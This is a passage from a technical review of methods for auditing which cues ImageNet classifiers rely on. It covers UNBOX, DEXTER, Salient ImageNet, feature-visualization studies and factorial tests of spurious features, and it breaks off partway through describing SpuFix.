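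Typing scenes raised the "space bar" score in ViT-B/16 whether or not the key was visible. ImageNet-1K has classes for computer keyboards and typewriter keyboards, so the lack of a better class does not explain this. Whether the score is a mistake depends on its size, since a probability of 0.9 would clearly be wrong but 0.03 might be reasonable for a picture of a keyboard. The descriptors add little evidence, because UNBOX keeps only single words and could not have kept "space bar" even if it scored higher than "typing".

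Carnemolla and colleagues say that, for "daisy", ResNet-50 focuses on the background vegetation rather than the shape of the flower, a claim that depends mainly on the Grad-CAM map. But a cell over the leaves can still contain information about the petals, because the receptive fields are so wide. The map also divides only the "daisy" logit among parts of the image, and many ImageNet photographs of birds and insects contain leaves too. If leaves raise the logits of "daisy", "bee" and "grasshopper" equally, they can dominate the daisy map without helping the classifier choose between these classes. Subtracting the "bee" map from the "daisy" map would show whether the leaves favour "daisy" over "bee".

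The map is most useful for "horizontal bar", the only case in which the researchers describe what Grad-CAM highlighted. The class often responds to straight lines, and the map often marks the edge of an unrelated object. If the generated image showed a bookshelf, for example, the image alone wouldn't reveal which part mattered, and the descriptor "bookshelf" would suggest that the books did. A map that peaked along one shelf would be a reason to test other straight edges, such as railings. However, the map wouldn't show whether the edge itself mattered or its colour or shading, and for a vision transformer it might change with the choice of layer.

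A straight edge is also a doubtful example of a spurious feature for this class, because a horizontal bar is itself long and straight, which makes straightness a core feature by Singla and Feizi's definition. ViT-B/16 may have learned it too loosely and applied it to other objects. This problem differs from relying on the gymnast or the sports hall, and it may need a different remedy. Training on photographs of bars without gymnasts would weaken the link with gymnasts, but it might not stop the classifier from mistaking a shelf for a bar.

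Carnemolla and colleagues add that reliance on scenes and geometric patterns is "even more pronounced" in ViT models. The examples can't support this comparison, because the three ViT classes differ from the three ResNet-50 classes. Typing scenes might raise the "space bar" score just as much in ResNet-50. The researchers searched all 30 classes on both classifiers, so they could have compared the results class by class.

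### How the cases compare with the Salient ImageNet labels

All six classes come from the 30 that Carnemolla and colleagues list in the appendix to *DEXTER*. Half of the 30 have five spurious labels, and the other half have five core labels. Snorkel, baseball player (listed as "ballplayer"), space bar and horizontal bar are in the spurious-feature group, while daisy and library are in the core-feature group.

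The labels for "daisy" and "library" are compatible with the UNBOX findings. Workers labelled the features of the robust ResNet-50, while UNBOX examined an ordinary ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and two networks can learn different cues from the same photographs. Workers also saw only five features per class, so a vegetation feature could have ranked sixth for "daisy".

However, the same explanation means that Salient ImageNet's labels cannot support the two new claims, that an ordinary ResNet-50 recognises daisies by the vegetation and that ViT-B/16 takes classrooms for libraries. These claims rest only on UNBOX's images, maps and words. An independent check could count how often ResNet-50 classifies real photographs of leaves without daisies as daisies, or how often ViT-B/16 classifies real photographs of classrooms without bookshelves as libraries.

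Agreement in the other four classes is weaker support than it may seem. In a random draw of six classes from the 30, at least four would come from the spurious-feature group about a third of the time. Membership in the group also shows only that all five features were spurious, not which cues they showed. Even a matching cue might have a different role in the two networks. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the spurious features in Salient ImageNet can trigger the class without the object, which is what UNBOX claims for typing scenes. The five spurious features also may not be five separate cues, since Neuhaus and colleagues found the network's top five features less diverse than the directions their method extracted.

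DEXTER's results allow a closer comparison because they include cues for the same classes in the robust ResNet-50. DEXTER wrote a report on each class, and a language model picked out the visual cues in each report. The researchers added these cues to a plain prompt and counted how many of 100 new images the network assigned to the class.

For "snorkel", the cues were young people and sharks. Adding them to the prompt raised the count from 41 to 94, which fits UNBOX's finding about marine animals. But the plain prompt was "A picture of a snorkel mask", so the generator may have drawn masks without tubes. Mentioning sharks may have moved the scene underwater and made a tube more likely, so part of the increase could come from the snorkel itself.

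The cues for "space bar" included grid layouts, framed artworks and black-and-white imagery, which are quite different from typing scenes. They raised the count from 6 to 57, perhaps because rows of frames resemble rows of keys. Both networks seem to respond to something other than the key, but the descriptions of their cues have almost nothing in common. An auditor who used the robust network's cues to correct ViT-B/16 would probably collect the wrong photographs.

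For "baseball player", the cues in the robust network were female athletes and a softball context, while UNBOX pointed to outdoor settings in the ordinary network. The plain prompt already succeeded 98 times out of 100, so these cues could raise the count by at most two. For "library", the DEXTER cues included books and a spacious room with furniture and people, and they raised the count from 76 to 97. The furnished room is compatible with UNBOX's classrooms, but books are clearly a core feature of a library. Because the prompt added all the cues at once, the increase can't be attributed to the room alone. For "daisy", the plain prompt succeeded every time, but a generated daisy usually has both petals and leaves, so this doesn't show which of them was responsible.

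### Dog sleds without sleds, and four classifiers compared

In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla and colleagues also examined the five main "dog sled" features of the robust ResNet-50, all of which Salient ImageNet labels as spurious. They searched for one word per feature, with 2,000 steps each, and generated images that strongly activated that feature. The images showed no sled for any of the five features. This comparison is more direct than the one for UNBOX because DEXTER and the human labels concern the same features in the same network.

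Pennisi and colleagues had seen the same thing in CaffeNet, where "dog sled" images showed dogs, snow and trees. Since CaffeNet and ResNet-50 have very different structures, the training photographs are a likely common cause. But the images don't show that a sled has no effect on the classifier. The word that activates a feature most strongly can hide other words that activate it almost as much, and the sled may have its own feature below the top five. The plain prompt "A picture of a dogsled" gave 98 successes out of 100, although most of those images presumably showed dogs and snow too.

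DEXTER's comparison of four ImageNet classifiers keeps the class fixed while changing the network. Carnemolla and colleagues compared ViT, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and the robust ResNet-50, and labelled each class in each network as "Biased" or "Not Biased". They highlight three results:

- "Lion" was unbiased in all four networks.
- "Jeep" was biased in ResNet-50 but not in the robust ResNet-50.
- "Baseball player" was biased in all four.

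The jeep result helps explain why the UNBOX findings can differ from the Salient ImageNet labels. All five jeep features in the robust network are core, which agrees with DEXTER's verdict for that network, but the ordinary ResNet-50 got the opposite verdict. If that second verdict is right, core labels for "daisy" in the robust network are weak evidence about "daisy" in the ordinary one.

The researchers suggest that the baseball result reflects bias in the dataset, since it appears in every network. This is plausible, and UNBOX's finding and the spurious labels also help make "baseball player" one of the better-supported cases. But the evidence isn't independent, because many of the same people developed DEXTER and UNBOX, and DEXTER used the same generator and language model for all four networks.

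A language model also strongly influences the verdicts. For a bias report, DEXTER collects 50 generated images that the classifier assigns to the class. GPT-4o mini captions them, and another instance of the same model reads the captions and writes the report. Its instructions require the report to end by stating whether the class is biased, but they set no numerical standard for bias. The unanimous verdict on lions shows that the model doesn't report bias in every class. But baseball players are the only people among the three highlighted classes, and a language model may be more likely to report bias when the pictures show people. The researchers could check this by giving it captions of images of people generated for a classifier known to be unbiased.

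Singla and Feizi selected internal features for Salient ImageNet by ranking them on weight multiplied by average activation, while DEXTER, which needs no photographs, ranks them by weight alone. Suppose one feature has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.5 and an average activation of 3. The first adds 0.2 to the logit on average and the second adds 1.5, but DEXTER would rank the first higher. DEXTER's images may therefore show a cue that strongly raises the logit when present but is rare in photographs of the class.

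### Whether people see the resemblance

Carnemolla and colleagues list human validation among UNBOX's contributions but report no results from a study with people. The closest evidence comes from *DEXTER*, for which researchers recruited 100 Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether generated images matched the regions highlighted in real photographs.

Each worker judged 15 images made by DEXTER or DiffExplainer to activate a particular internal feature. Each generated image appeared beside a real photograph, on which a heatmap from Salient ImageNet marked in red where the feature responded. The workers chose whether the red area resembled the generated image in shape, colour, texture, material, meaning, context, several of these or none, and had to explain their answer in writing.

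Workers reported similarities of meaning or context more often for DEXTER, and similarities of shape, colour or texture more often for DiffExplainer. They chose "none" less often for DEXTER. This fits the design of the two methods, since DiffExplainer's soft prompts can produce abstract patterns with the right colours and textures, while DEXTER must describe the feature in real words, which usually leads to a recognisable scene.

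The researchers counted "several elements" as a conceptual similarity, along with meaning and context. A worker who noticed the same shape and colour might have chosen that answer without seeing any similarity in meaning. DEXTER's advantage on conceptual features may therefore include some answers about appearance. DEXTER's lower share of "none" answers doesn't depend on this grouping and is easier to interpret.

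A chi-square test gave 15.36 with p = 0.032, so the difference between the methods is statistically significant at the 5% level. That p-value corresponds to a comparison of all eight answers. The test assumes that the answers are independent, but each worker gave 15 answers, and each feature averaged between ten and eleven answers per method. Some workers may have chosen "none" more readily than others, and a few striking images could have influenced many answers. Because the p-value is close to 0.05, the difference might not be significant in a test that allowed for these patterns.

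The study also didn't measure how often workers would report a similarity by chance. The researchers could have checked this by pairing some photographs with images generated for unrelated features. Many outdoor photographs share greenery or sky, so the rate might be fairly high. The comparison between DEXTER and DiffExplainer can still be fair without this baseline, but it doesn't show how well either method matches the features in absolute terms.

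Even a perfect match between the red area and the generated image would show only what activates an internal feature, not how much that feature affects the class. If both show a husky, workers should report a similarity whether the feature adds 3 points to the "dog sled" logit or almost nothing.

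## Cues that come from the generator, the language model or the search

A cue can recur in UNBOX's high-scoring images even if the classifier doesn't use it. A language model writes the prompts, a diffusion model generates the images, and the search keeps whatever scores best, and any of these can make the cue recur. For example, if ResNet-50 recognised snorkels by the tube alone, the high-scoring images for "snorkel" could still be full of water. The auditor therefore has to rule out these other sources before concluding that the classifier relies on the cue.

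### Objects that the generator draws together

A diffusion model learns from captioned pictures, and most pictures of snorkels probably show water. When a prompt mentions a snorkel, the model may add water even if the prompt doesn't ask for it. To measure how often this happens, the auditor can generate 100 images from the prompt "a picture of a snorkel" without using the classifier. If 95 of them contain water, and 95 of 100 high-scoring images do too, the water in the high-scoring images is no evidence about the classifier. If only 60 of the images generated without the classifier contain water, the search has favoured scenes with water. That is some evidence that the classifier relies on water, although the snorkel might also be easier to see in those scenes.

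The association can also work in reverse. Asked for a reef, the generator may add a snorkeller. Suppose a classifier that ignores water gives "snorkel" a probability of 0.9 when a tube is visible and 0.01 when it isn't, and the generator draws a snorkeller in 20% of its reef images. The average score for "reef" is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188

This is almost 19 times the score of a word whose images never include a tube. "Reef" would become a descriptor, even though the reef itself adds nothing to the score.

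Removing the images that contain a tube should bring the average back to 0.01, but tubes are small and easy to miss. If the auditor overlooks two of the 20 tubes in 100 reef images, the 82 images left average 0.032, about three times the true value. The individual scores are more informative. Two images at 0.9 and 80 at 0.01 suggest overlooked tubes, while moderately raised scores across most of the 82 would suggest that the reef matters.

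Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, call this a key drawback of visualizations made with generative models, because it is unclear which content comes from the network and which from the generator. A second generator can help separate the two. If another diffusion model, given the same prompts, produces images that lack the water but still score high, the water probably came from the first generator. If the water remains, the test is less conclusive, because both generators may have learned from similar pictures.

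### Words that the language model expects

UNBOX doesn't give its language model the name of the target class, but the model may infer it. If a swimming pool raises the score and a reef raises it further, "snorkel" is a reasonable guess. The model may then propose masks, fins and tropical fish because they appear in texts about snorkelling, and the resulting descriptors would partly describe snorkelling in general rather than what the classifier relies on.

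The classifier scores each word's image, which filters out many poor guesses. A stereotype can still pass if the generator adds a snorkeller to its image or if the list of five has room for low-scoring words. The search can also miss cues that the language model doesn't associate with the class. Few texts connect snorkels with watermarks, so UNBOX might never test a watermark that appears in many of the training photographs.

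To measure this influence, the auditor can ask the same language model for 20 words about snorkelling, with no feedback from the classifier, and score images of each. If these words do as well as UNBOX's descriptors, the search has added little beyond what the language model produces on its own. Carnemolla and colleagues report no such control. They compare UNBOX with random words, which shows that its descriptors are related to the class, but not whether the relation comes from the classifier or the language model.

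A word can be right even if a language model could have guessed it. "Reef", for example, is still good evidence if it scores highly on many new images without tubes.

The same concern applies more directly to DEXTER's written reports, because GPT-4o mini receives the class name along with the captions. It could write about skiing from general knowledge even if the captions contained little information. Carnemolla and colleagues checked for such inventions by adding phrases from each report to the plain prompt, as in the "snorkel" example earlier. Across all 30 classes, the robust ResNet-50 assigned an average of 64.7 out of 100 images to the target class with the plain prompt and 81.1 with the added phrases, a gain with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 25 points. The plain prompt already succeeded every time in nine classes. Of the other 21, 20 improved and only "rifle" got worse, from 85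 to 68, with added phrases such as "individuals in dark clothing".

The researchers conclude that the reports reflect the classifier and not the language model's inventions. The phrases do help the generator produce images that the classifier recognises, but a good guess from general knowledge could do the same. For "puck", phrases about ice hockey games raised the count from 0 to 79, but GPT-4o mini could have connected pucks with hockey without any captions. For "miniskirt", the phrase "women wearing miniskirts", which mostly repeats the class name, raised the count from 19 to 100.

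ChatGPT's own descriptions did worse than the plain class names. This weakens the objection because it suggests that general knowledge alone doesn't raise the score, so the captions may have contributed something useful. But ChatGPT's descriptions may also have differed from the short phrases in length and style. A fairer control would add phrases that GPT-4o mini wrote without seeing any captions.

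### Artefacts of one-step images

UNBOX's generator draws each image in a single denoising step, which saves time but may leave smeared textures, soft outlines or repeated patterns that a classifier may respond to. For example, if a rough image of a reef contains round blotches that resemble bubbles, the blotches might raise the "bubble" score, and the auditor would attribute the increase to the reef.

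An artefact that appears in every image would raise all the scores and leave the ranking of the words mostly unchanged, though it could still push many prompts above UNBOX's low threshold of 0.01. An artefact that appears only with certain content, such as rippled patterns in pictures of water, is more misleading because it raises the scores of particular words.

The auditor can check for both by generating new images from the high-scoring prompts with more denoising steps. If the reef images look sharper, still show a reef and no longer score highly, the original scores probably came from artefacts. The comparison needs many images per prompt, because extra steps can also change what the images show. Scoring one-step images of unrelated subjects, such as chairs and brick walls, would show whether the artefacts raise the score in general. Carnemolla and colleagues report neither comparison.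 Photographs of reefs provide another test, since they contain no generator artefacts.

### Lucky words among many trials

UNBOX scores each candidate word on one image, so an irrelevant word can become a descriptor by luck. Suppose the search tries 203 words. Three are real cues, each with a 60% chance of a high score on any one image. The other 200 are irrelevant, but each has a 2% chance of a high score because the generator occasionally adds something the classifier responds to.

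On average, 200 × 0.02 = 4 irrelevant words and 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 real cues score highly, so more than two thirds of the high-scoring words are irrelevant. UNBOX keeps only five words, and in 37% of such searches at least five irrelevant words score highly, enough to fill the whole list.

The stored scores overstate how well these words work, because the search kept each word for its best result. If a lucky image scored 0.6 and the word's other images usually score 0.001, the average over new images is only about 0.013.

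Generating more images reduces the problem, provided each starts from different noise. The seed, a number that the user can set, determines the starting noise, so ten images with the same prompt and seed are identical. The table compares three procedures for the invented search. The second and third keep a word only if at least three of its ten or 20 images score highly.

| Procedure | Images generated | Irrelevant words kept | Real cues kept |
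|---|---|---|---|
| One image per word | 203 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Ten images per word | 2,030 | 0.17 | 2.96 |
| One image per word, then 20 new images for each high scorer | about 319 | 0.03 | 1.8 |

Testing every word on ten images removes nearly all the false descriptors and keeps nearly all the real ones, but it takes ten times as many images. Retesting only the high scorers takes far fewer images, but it misses an average of 1.2 of the three real cues because they happened to score badly on their first image. The first image should not count towards the 20, because the search selected the word for its high score on that image.

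The 2% rate is invented, but an auditor can measure the real one by scoring one image for each of several hundred random nouns and counting how often a word with no obvious connection to the class gets a high score. If the rate is one in 1,000, one image per word may be enough for a first search, but if it is one in 20, even a full list of high-scoring words means very little without new images.

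Repetition removes only errors due to chance. If the generator adds a snorkeller to 20% of its reef images, 1,000 new images will give a very precise average for "reef", but it will still be about 0.188.

### DEXTER's tests with new seeds and a wrong starting word

Carnemolla and colleagues generated the three batches per prompt mentioned earlier to test how much DEXTER's scores vary with random noise. For "volleyball", where about 55% of the images succeeded, the standard deviation between batches was only 2.5 images out of 100. For "ski" it was 1.6, and every image succeeded for "lion" and "patio".

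These differences are no larger than chance would produce. A prompt that succeeds 55% of the time should vary by about five images between batches of 100. The prompts therefore have stable success rates with this generator and classifier. But stable rates don't show where an image's content comes from. A generator that puts water around every snorkel produces equally stable scores whether or not the classifier uses the water.

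Carnemolla and colleagues also tested whether the search depends on its starting point. They put a wrong target word at the start, such as "lion" when the target class was "tiger", and repeated the search for the 30 classes. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier assigned to the target class.

| Start | Spurious-feature classes | Core-feature classes | All 30 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
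| Wrong word planted | 65.3 | 88.4 | 76.8 |
| Ordinary random start | 63.0 | 87.6 | 75.4 |

The planted word did no visible harm. The slightly higher score after a wrong start is probably chance, since results differ widely between classes.

However, the test may have been easy to pass. In the published method, a new word must have a lower loss than a reference value, which starts at infinity. The first word BERT proposes would therefore replace "lion", however badly it scored. Unless the researchers gave "lion" a finite reference loss, which they don't mention, it had almost no influence on the search.

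They also compared the sequences of target words and argue that both starts lead to the most meaningful word. For the class "patio", the ordinary search ended at the word "patio". After the planted start, it moved from "restaurant" through "school", "house" and "pool" to "residence". Pictures of residences and patios may both score well, but one might show a front door and a driveway, and the other a table and potted plants. The search can thus end at different words for the same class, and an object that appears in the pictures for only one of them may have little to do with the classifier.

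Testing the generator's influence would require changing the generator. Suppose Stable Diffusion adds potted plants to nearly every patio. The plants would appear in every batch, whether the search had a random start or a wrong one, and the classifier would keep choosing "patio". Both of DEXTER's tests would succeed even if removing the plants never changed the classifier's score. The tests show that the search can find prompts for the target class and that those prompts keep working, but not that the classifier responds to everything in the pictures.

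### Cues without a name

A search over words can also miss a cue that the classifier uses. Carnemolla and colleagues explain UNBOX's failure on "howler monkey", a class with dense foliage in many of its photographs, in this way. If the classifier depends on fine colour patterns or the shapes of small patches of leaf, changing a few words in the prompt may hardly affect the score, and the search oscillates.

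UNBOX's rules can make this worse. Suppose "dense leaves", "thick jungle foliage" and "tangled vines" score 0.00031, 0.00035 and 0.00033. UNBOX counts such small differences as no change, and after three steps without a change the feedback agent has to try another subject or setting. The search may therefore stop trying jungle scenes even though they are the right surroundings, because none of these phrases produced the particular texture that the classifier responds to.

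The search may also settle on an object that happens to have the texture the classifier responds to. If that texture is narrow parallel ridges, the descriptors might be "radiator", "corduroy" and "shell". Each could score well on many fresh images, but the list would name three unrelated things and not the ridges they share. An auditor who finds such unrelated descriptors should look for a common texture or shape and test it on other objects.

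The howler monkey failure may also have a simpler cause. In the DEXTER experiments, the robust ResNet-50 assigned none of 100 images generated from "A picture of a howler monkey" to that class. The generator may have drawn the wrong kind of monkey, or the classifier may have preferred one of ImageNet's other monkey classes. Adding "lush, green environments" and "natural habitat" to the prompt got some images classified as howler monkeys, so ordinary words could convey at least part of what that network needed. UNBOX examined other networks with a newer generator, so the DEXTER result doesn't refute the researchers' explanation, but it makes it less certain because a search may do poorly on a class whose own name doesn't work as a prompt.

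Real photographs can help distinguish these explanations. If photographs of foliage without monkeys score highly, the classifier responds to a cue that the search did not express. If photographs score highly only when they show howler monkeys, and generated images of the monkeys don't score highly, the generator is more likely the problem.

### Whether optimized images help people predict a network

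Even an image free of all these problems may reveal little about how a classifier treats photographs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), using feature visualizations, which are images optimized to activate an internal unit of a network. If these images show what causes a unit to respond, people who have seen them should be able to predict how hiding part of a photograph will change the unit's response.

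The researchers used Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. They chose a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different area. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Before deciding, most of them saw nine reference images for the unit, and one group saw none. Each of the five groups contributed 50 sessions. The table gives the share of correct answers. Guessing would give 50%.

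| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimized images | 67–68% |
| Photographs, alone or mixed with optimized images, or blurred except for one patch | 66–67% |

The optimized images raised scores by seven or eight percentage points, but photographs that strongly activated the unit helped about as much. People could also do fairly well without any reference images, since always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible gave 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the other participants, so lack of effort or expertise doesn't explain the low scores.

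This test was fairly easy, because the researchers chose the two squares whose effects differed most. But the square had a fixed size and may have covered several features. The study also concerned internal units and the abstract images of older methods. People might learn more from DEXTER's realistic pictures, but participants in its user study judged resemblance rather than predicting the effect of a change.

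Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, then asked whether optimized images could be entirely misleading. They built a circuit that made a unit respond to feathers in photographs while its feature visualization showed a donut. It combines a feather unit F, a donut unit D and a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized image. In simplified form, the new unit A computes

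A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so ReLU sets the first term to zero and A equals F. For an optimized image, E is 0, so the second term becomes zero and A equals D. The search therefore produces a donut, although the unit ignores donuts in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the whole last layer of Inception-V1. This gave every class a false visualization but lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They did something similar in one layer of a ResNet-50 by adding units that did not activate for any natural image. The visualizations of all 512 units in the layer became nearly identical, and accuracy didn't change.

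Ordinary developers don't build such circuits, but a company might want to hide a bias from an outside auditor. In principle, it could also train a model to recognise images from popular diffusion models and treat them differently, which could mislead UNBOX or DEXTER. Testing each suspected cue on photographs would make this deception harder.

The researchers also examined an unaltered network. In each layer of Inception-V1, they compared the activations for optimized images of a class with those for photographs of the same class, using rank correlation. They rescaled the result as

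r = (v − d) / (s − d)

where v is the correlation between an optimized image and photographs of its class, s the correlation between photographs of the same class, and d the correlation between photographs of different classes. If v is 0.13, s is 0.40 and d is 0.10, for instance, r is 0.1. A value of 1 means that the optimized image resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do.

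In roughly the first two thirds of the network, r was close to zero. It rose only in the later layers, where a rise was almost inevitable because the search had optimized the image for an output in the last layer. A picture can thus activate "cat" strongly while most of the network responds to it quite differently than to a photograph of a cat. This is strong evidence that those visualizations don't explain how Inception-V1 recognises photographs.

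The result may not hold for diffusion images, which look much more like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new visualization method run this check, but Carnemolla and colleagues don't report running it for DEXTER or UNBOX. If a generated snorkel image has no tube, photographs of snorkels may activate different features because they contain tubes. A low value wouldn't necessarily mean that the generated image is unnatural. Photographs of reefs without snorkels would be a fairer comparison.

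Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing where a function reaches its maximum and minimum does little to help predict its other values. If a score ranges from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 for every new image is never wrong by more than 0.5. For neural networks in general, knowing the two extreme images doesn't guarantee a smaller maximum error. For example, two classifiers might both give their highest "snorkel" score to the same reef image, while one gives 0.9 to a snorkel on a towel and the other gives it 0.05.

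This result concerns what can be guaranteed, not how typical networks behave. The small improvement in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment shows that optimized images can carry some useful information. UNBOX and DEXTER also produce many images for a class, which give more information than a single maximum. Even so, the proof supports the researchers' advice to use such images for exploration, not confirmation. A reef in a high-scoring image is a good reason to test reefs, but it doesn't show how the classifier will score a snorkel on a towel.

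In *VITAL*, Görgün and colleagues tried to make optimized images more faithful by matching the distribution of activations in real reference images instead of maximizing activation. For each channel in selected layers, their method sorts the activations of the optimized and reference images, pairs them by rank and reduces the squared differences. For example, a feature might have activations of 0, 0, 1 and 7 in four cells of a typical photograph, but 6, 6, 6 and 6 in an optimized image that repeats the same pattern everywhere. The mean squared difference is 24.5, and the easiest way to lower it is to remove most of the repetitions.

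VITAL needs no image generator, so it avoids content that a generator might invent. But its references for a class are random photographs of that class. If most of the snorkel photographs show water, matching their activations will tend to put water into the image even if the final layer gives water no weight. VITAL can reduce this problem by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the target, which the researchers do mainly for internal units. Their example is grass, which often appears with birds but should be irrelevant to a unit for beaks. The result then depends on how accurate the relevance estimates are.

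Görgün and colleagues report, based partly on a study with people, that VITAL's images are easier to understand than those of earlier methods. But someone who sees a clear picture of a snorkeller in the sea may still be unable to predict from it whether the snorkel score would fall if the water were removed.

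## Changing a suspected cue to see whether the score changes

The most direct way to find out whether ResNet-50 relies on water to recognise snorkels is to change the water and compare the scores. A high score on a single image doesn't show which of its contents the classifier uses. If a picture of a snorkeller in the sea has a snorkel probability of 0.90, its contents, including the tube, the mask, the swimmer, the water and their arrangement, are together sufficient for that score, but the classifier may ignore any of these.

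A cue is sufficient for a class if the classifier chooses the class when an image shows the cue but not the object. It is necessary if the classifier stops choosing the class when the cue is missing. Both can vary from image to image, so an auditor needs averages over many images. The table gives average snorkel probabilities for four invented classifiers.

| Classifier | Snorkel and water | Snorkel only | Water only | Neither |
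|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies only on the snorkel | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Relies only on the water | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Needs both | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Accepts either | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

A search for high-scoring images could end with the same image of a snorkeller in the sea for all four classifiers. To tell the classifiers apart, the auditor also needs images with only one of the two cues and images with neither.

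### The four-cell test

Statisticians call this a two-by-two factorial design. The auditor collects many images for each of the four cells and compares the average scores. Suppose 100 images per cell give these invented probabilities:

| | Water | No water |
|---|---|---|
| Snorkel | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| No snorkel | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Water raises the probability by 0.55 when a snorkel is present and by 0.38 when it isn't. The average effect of water is the mean of the two:

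½ [(0.90 − 0.35) + (0.40 − 0.02)] = 0.465

The average effect of the snorkel is

½ [(0.90 − 0.40) + (0.35 − 0.02)] = 0.415

The interaction is the difference between the two effects of water:

(0.90 − 0.35) − (0.40 − 0.02) = 0.17

This classifier relies on both cues, and water adds more to the probability when there is also a snorkel. Neither cue alone brings the probability to 0.5, but the classifier may still predict "snorkel" at 0.40 if the remaining 0.60 is spread across the other 999 classes. Even the images with neither cue would pass UNBOX's threshold of 0.01.

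The auditor should report the interaction along with the average effects. In the earlier table, water has an average effect of 0.44 on both the classifier that needs both cues and the one that accepts either, but the interactions are +0.88 and −0.88, respectively.

The number of images matters most for the interaction, because it combines the random errors of all four cells. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.2 with both cues, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.05 with neither. With 100 images per cell, the standard error is about 0.02 for each average effect and 0.05 for the interaction. With ten images per cell, the interaction's standard error rises to 0.15, so a value of 0.17 would be weak evidence of an interaction. Even with 100 images per cell, the auditor couldn't conclude that water matters more than the snorkel, because their average effects differ by only 0.05, with a standard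 error of 0.04. This difference equals the one between the water-only and snorkel-only cells.

The auditor must also sort the images by what they show, not by their prompts, because the generator may add a snorkel to a water-only scene. Replacing the sea with a towel may also make the snorkel larger and easier to see, which would make the water seem less important than it is. Using several settings, such as a towel, a shop shelf and a wooden floor, makes it less likely that one of them determines the result.

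### How the scale can reverse the interaction

An interaction in probabilities may disappear or change sign in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The four cell averages correspond to these log-odds:

| | Water | No water | Effect of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel | 2.20 | −0.62 | 2.82 |
| No snorkel | −0.41 | −3.89 | 3.49 |

Water now has a smaller effect when a snorkel is present, and the interaction is −0.67 instead of +0.17. Both results are correct. Probabilities measure how much water changes the classifier's output, and log-odds measure how much it shifts the balance of evidence between "snorkel" and the other classes. An auditor should use probabilities or the share of images assigned to the class to estimate how often pictures of the sea will cause mistakes, and should also check the log-odds to find out whether the classifier combines two cues in a special way.

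The auditor should convert each image's probability to log-odds before averaging, because the average of the log-odds can differ greatly from the log-odds of the average. If half the snorkel-only images have a probability of 0.70 and the other half 0.0001, the average probability is about 0.35, which corresponds to log-odds of −0.6, but the average of the log-odds is −4.2. A plot of the individual scores would also show that a snorkel alone is often enough for a high score in one half of the images and almost never in the other.

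With white-box access, the auditor can also record the snorkel logit. ImageNet-1K has a "bath towel" class, so moving a snorkel from the sea to a towel could lower the snorkel probability by raising the "bath towel" logit. If the snorkel logit stays the same, the probability fell because of the towel, not the missing water.

### Real photographs of the cue without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues used real photographs to test whether a cue is sufficient without the object. They argue against masking because a mask in the shape of the object still shows its outline, while a rectangle large enough to hide the outline may also cover much of the scene. Photographs avoid both problems, but someone has to find pictures that show the cue without the object.

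Neuhaus and colleagues found them with the help of a robust ResNet-50. For each training photograph of a class, they multiplied every internal activation by its weight for the class. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these products varied most between photographs. The logit is a sum over these directions:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + constant

where αₗ(x) is the contribution of direction l. For "hummingbird", one direction captured bird feeders. A researcher inspected ten directions for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours, and a second person checked the suspicious ones. They agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

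The researchers then ranked the nine million photographs of the OpenImages collection by αₗ and searched the top of each ranking. They kept a photograph only if two people agreed that it showed the cue but not the object, and at least two of four classifiers predicted the class. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, contains 75 photographs for each of 100 chosen features, 7,500 in all.

Some of the photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues show are especially convincing because they contain an object from another ImageNet class. Four classifiers labeled pictures of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although ImageNet also has a "bee" class. A missing class can't explain these mistakes, though it might explain why a classifier labels a classroom "library".

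To compare classifiers, the researchers measured how well the class probability separates ordinary test photographs of the class from cue-only photographs. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a random test photograph of the class gets a higher class probability than a random cue-only photograph. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives the average AUC over the 100 classes.

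| Classifier | Training | AUC | AUC after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1K | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 0.917 | 0.925 |

The robust ResNet-50 assigns the higher probability to a cue-only photograph 37% of the time. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset helps both of the other networks. One likely reason is that flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus have their own classes in that dataset.

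The robust ResNet-50 helped to select the photographs, so its AUC probably overstates its weakness relative to the other networks. A low AUC can also come from the test photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues note that in classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", the object is often outside the cropped test image, so both groups may show only the surroundings.

A high AUC doesn't rule out reliance on water either. In the invented example, the snorkel probability averages 0.90 for images with both a snorkel and water, and 0.40 for images with water alone. If the individual scores stayed close to these averages, the AUC would be 1, even though water without a snorkel raises the average probability from 0.02 to 0.40. Of the four cells, the AUC compares only the two with water, so it leaves out the images with neither cue, which are needed to measure this effect.

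SpuFix, in the last column, changes the classifier instead of the image. Whenever a spurious direction adds to the logit, SpuFix subtracts that contribution:

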